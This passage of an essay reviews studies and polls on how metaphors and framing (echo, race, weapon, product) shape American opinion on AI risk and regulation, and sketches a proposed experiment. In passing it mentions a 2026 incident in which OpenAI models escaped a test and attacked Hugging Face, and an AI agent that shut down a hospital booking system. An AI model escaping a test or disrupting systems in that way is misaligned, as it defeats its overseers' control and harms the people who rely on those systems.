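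FrameWorks also tested sound metaphors. A message saying that AI "echoes" the biases of society barely increased agreement that biased AI causes harm (by 1.8%). When the message said that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, agreement rose by 6.5%. Both messages used the echo metaphor, so the claim about power probably caused the larger increase. Another message, in which AI "amplifies" bias, made people about 4% less likely to think that AI is unbiased. But the control group had read nothing, so its explanation of how bias gets into AI might have had the same effect without the metaphor.

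These are changes in what people believe about AI. FrameWorks also asked about policies, such as allowing citizens to sue companies whose AI products cause harm, but the results it published to back its recommendations show no change in support for those policies.

FrameWorks also found in its interviews that people tend to blame a few "bad actors" who misuse AI rather than the companies that make it. The experiments in which participants blamed developers heavily may have had a different result because their stories mentioned a developer, whereas people talking freely about AI may not think of one.

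The FrameWorks Institute treats fear of an AI takeover as a misconception, and it considered it a success when people in its focus groups stopped talking about AI taking over and began talking about a technology that humans control. That view was easier to defend in 2023 than after the Hugging Face attack in 2026, which nobody had ordered. People still built the OpenAI models involved and designed the test the models escaped from, so the messages about human decisions remain accurate. But those messages could reassure readers too much if they suggest that whoever designs a system can always control it.

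A research firm later used the same incident to make the opposite case. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script cited warnings about catastrophic risk from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed implausible to them.

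This suggests that a real event can persuade people who distrust the usual messengers, which is plausible. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. It also didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. The summary omits the number of participants and who paid for the research, and describes its main finding as a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". The aim was evidently to find a persuasive message, so the results need an independent test.

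Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates may not have needed to convince them that AI is like a bomb. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives liked these specific measures more than the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

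### The comparisons people choose themselves

Politicians and company leaders often compare AI to weapons and wars, but the public seldom does. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" in their own words. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted them into 20 groups, first with software and then by human judgment.

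The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). The most negative comparison was to a thief (57 answers, or 0.5%). None of the 20 groups was about weapons, war or disease. The Terminator appeared only as an example within the robot group. A few answers came close to a warning, such as one that compared AI to a tame wolf because it is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous".

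Some weapon comparisons may have gone uncounted, because about 1,160 answers didn't fit any group. The question was also about the best metaphor for "how AI works", which makes people more likely to think of a calculator or a librarian. A question about what AI might do to the world, or about competition with China, would probably have produced more comparisons to bombs and races. Still, people who use a chatbot to write emails have little reason to think of it as a weapon, so a speaker who calls it one is asking them to set aside their own experience.

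The metaphors people used for AI became friendlier during the study. The share of answers that described AI in human terms rose by 34%, and the warmth of the answers, as measured by a computer, rose by 41%. More people compared AI to a friend or a teacher, and fewer to a computer. The metaphors helped predict how much people trusted AI, but they may not have caused that trust, since someone who already likes a chatbot is more likely to call it a friend.

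In 2018, the public rated AI well below the dangers that experts placed beside it five years later in the Center for AI Safety's statement. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people rated the likely impact of 15 global risks. Weapons of mass destruction scored highest, at 3.04, and infectious diseases scored 2.69. AI scored 2.29, and only a failure to deal with climate change scored lower. The survey came before both the statement and the popularity of chatbots, so opinion may have changed a lot since.

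### Winning and safety in the polls

Polls show what people want before anyone tries to persuade them, but they can't show a metaphor's effect unless they randomly vary the wording. Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, and race language appeals to that wish. Gallup asked about it in a 2025 survey, which Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. RAND asked 2,000 people for *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), and Pew Research Center asked 3,488 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

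Other polls asked about rules for AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for such rules, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Two polls of registered voters mentioned China in the question. Change Research surveyed 2,702 people, as reported in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), and Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000.

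| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Is it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries? | 79% said it was |
| RAND | How important is US leadership, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest")? | 72% chose 6 or more, 37% chose 10 |
| Pew Research Center | How important is it for the US to be "the world's leader" in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
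| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety and data security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
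| Swartz | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority chose stricter rules (no percentage given) |
| Napolitan News Service | Which is the bigger risk, "limited government regulation" or strict rules that might let countries like China lead? | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict rules |

The first three results are closer than they look. Gallup's 79% includes people who think American leadership is "somewhat" important, but Pew's 43% doesn't. Including them would raise Pew's figure to 77%. RAND's 72% is the share who chose any number above the midpoint, and its two questions about leadership didn't ask anyone to rank AI against health care or the cost of living. RAND still called its result a "resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a competition America must win, and said people appeared to want this as a top national priority.

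Support for leading in AI also varies widely between groups. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The figure was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. Older Republicans will therefore be more receptive to a promise to win the AI race, whatever metaphor the speaker uses.

Many people want both American leadership in AI and safety rules. In Gallup's survey, 79% wanted America to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development. These add up to 159%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 59% held both views. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology, so it had no obvious interest in finding so much support for slower development.

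A person can want America to lead in AI and also believe that safety rules are worth some delay. These views conflict only if the rules would make America lose its lead, as people who use race language against regulation usually claim.

Support for AI rules seems to weaken when a survey question names China. Supporters of rules led by 71 points in Gallup's survey, which mentioned only slower development, but by 10 points in Napolitan's, which named China. That comparison exaggerates the effect of naming China, because Napolitan also described the rules as "strict" and asked about risk rather than what people wanted. About a quarter of its sample chose neither answer. Swartz also named China, but still found that a majority wanted stricter rules and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

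Americans choose rules even though many think their country is already behind in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, and only 12% said the United States was. A speech warning that China is about to overtake America would therefore tell many listeners something they already believe, and may do less to change their minds about regulation than the speaker hopes.

The AI Policy Institute's poll shows most clearly that support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. Respondents chose between a ban on a local data centre, worded the same way each time, and an alternative. When the alternative was to build it under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to build it with mandatory safeguards, 38% did. Respondents also chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but chose mandatory standards over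 a ban by 66% to 21%.

The 19-point change in support for the data centre ban is several times larger than any change produced by Zhang and Dafoe's messages. But it isn't a framing effect, because the two questions offered different choices. Someone can consistently reject an unregulated data centre and accept a regulated one. A politician who wants less regulation therefore gains more by persuading voters that the only choices are a ban and a free market, or strict rules and a Chinese victory, than by finding a better word for the competition. The institute did something similar in favour of regulation, since its description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, which makes them hard to refuse.

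Answers to questions about working with other countries depend just as much on the wording. In the Gallup survey, 42% wanted America to develop AI with a broad group of allies, 19% with a few close allies and 14% alone. But in Fox News (2026), 51% of registered voters favoured coordinating with other countries on AI rules and 49% favoured acting independently. Gallup asked about building AI with "allies and friendly countries", which is easier to support than sharing control over the rules.

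### Choosing between whole proposals

A question with two options can make a preference look stronger than it would be in practice, because real laws combine several features. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, addressed this problem with a conjoint experiment. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

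Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), who wrote them (governments or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally). Because these features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one contributed to people's choices.

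A proposal's purpose affected people's choices most. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. This gap slightly understates the preference because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When the purposes differed, people chose the more safety-focused proposal roughly 60% of the time, a clear preference but much less lopsided than Gallup's 80% to 9%.

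The experiment covered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and people's preference for safety was about equally strong in all three, even though the introduction to the warfare questions mentioned battlefield advantage as well as the risks. This suggests that thinking about war doesn't make people want faster development regardless of the risks. People also supported international rules more for AI in warfare than for AI in work or policing. But the warfare questions were about AI that armies use, so they don't show how people respond when someone describes ordinary AI in terms of war.

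China and the United States, the two countries said to be racing, were the only ones of the seven where people didn't favour international rules. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference, which fits the even split in the Fox News poll. Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest of any country. Chinese participants also leaned towards safety, but not by a statistically significant margin.

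Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs gave safety less priority than everyone else did. Most senior officials and executives belong to this group, which may help explain why talk of an AI race is more common in government than the polls suggest. However, a survey of the general public can't show what officials think.

### The missing experiment

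None of these studies compares the main metaphors for AI while keeping the facts the same. Zhang and Dafoe told every group about an AI arms race, Bingaman and colleagues compared a warning about AI with a promise of its benefits, and FrameWorks compared messages with no message. The experiments that described AI as an agent or an instrument measured blame but did not test weapon, race or disease metaphors.

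A better experiment could use a short news report about the hospital whose AI agent shut down its booking system. Every version would give the same facts in the same order, name no speakers, and mention the company, the hospital and the administrator equally often. Only the metaphor would differ between versions, and it would appear from the first sentence.

| Version | First sentence | Prediction to test |
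|---|---|---|
| Plain | AI agents can do serious damage, and one has just done some at a hospital. | None; this is the control |
| Weapon | AI agents are loaded guns, and one has just gone off in a hospital. | More blame for the administrator |
| Race | AI companies are in an arms race, and a hospital has just been caught in it. | Less blame for the company |
| Pandemic | AI failures are an epidemic, and a hospital has just caught one. | More support for compulsory incident reports |
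| Product | AI agents are products, and one has just failed at a hospital. | More blame for the company and more support for compensation |

The product version isn't really a metaphor, because companies do sell AI agents. It tests whether a plain reminder of that fact has more effect than a vivid comparison. As in the crime experiments, the plain version may sound less alarming than the metaphors. A second plain version, as frightening as the metaphors, would separate the effect of alarm from that of the comparison. People who aren't taking part in the experiment should rate how alarming each of the six versions is before it begins.

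Participants would rate separately how much they blame the company, the hospital, the administrator and the AI, so that blaming one wouldn't automatically excuse another. They would also say who should prevent the next incident. They would then write what the government should do, and afterwards choose from a list that included licences, incident reports, compensation and no new rules. This would show whether metaphors affect written answers more than choices from a list, as they seemed to in the crime studies.

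The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If metaphors for AI work about as well as the average metaphor in persuasion experiments, d is 0.18 and n is about 480. Six versions would then need about 2,900 people, which is affordable for an online survey.

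The effect could easily be smaller. The average effect of political metaphors was 0.11, which would take about 1,300 people per group to detect. In experiments that changed only metaphorical words, the average was 0.04, which would take 9,800 per group. A study with 480 people per group could therefore miss the usual effect of a political metaphor. If it found no effect, it would also have to report the range of effects it could rule out.

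The researchers should also repeat the questions three or four weeks later, without showing the report again, to see whether a metaphor changes people's minds beyond the first survey. Some participants could read a rival version between the two surveys. If 30% of participants didn't return, the researchers would need to start with about 690 per group, or a little over 4,100 in total.

Testing "the AI war" requires a second story, about competition between countries, because the hospital story can't be used for this. One version would present China as the enemy, another would present uncontrolled AI as the enemy, and a third would use plain language.

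Finally, the researchers could tell half the readers of each hospital report that the company had skipped a safety test, then compare the effect of that fact with the effect of the metaphor. If the skipped test raised the blame readers assigned to the company by 30 points out of 100 and the choice of metaphor changed it by two, a journalist with room for one more sentence should use it to report the skipped test.
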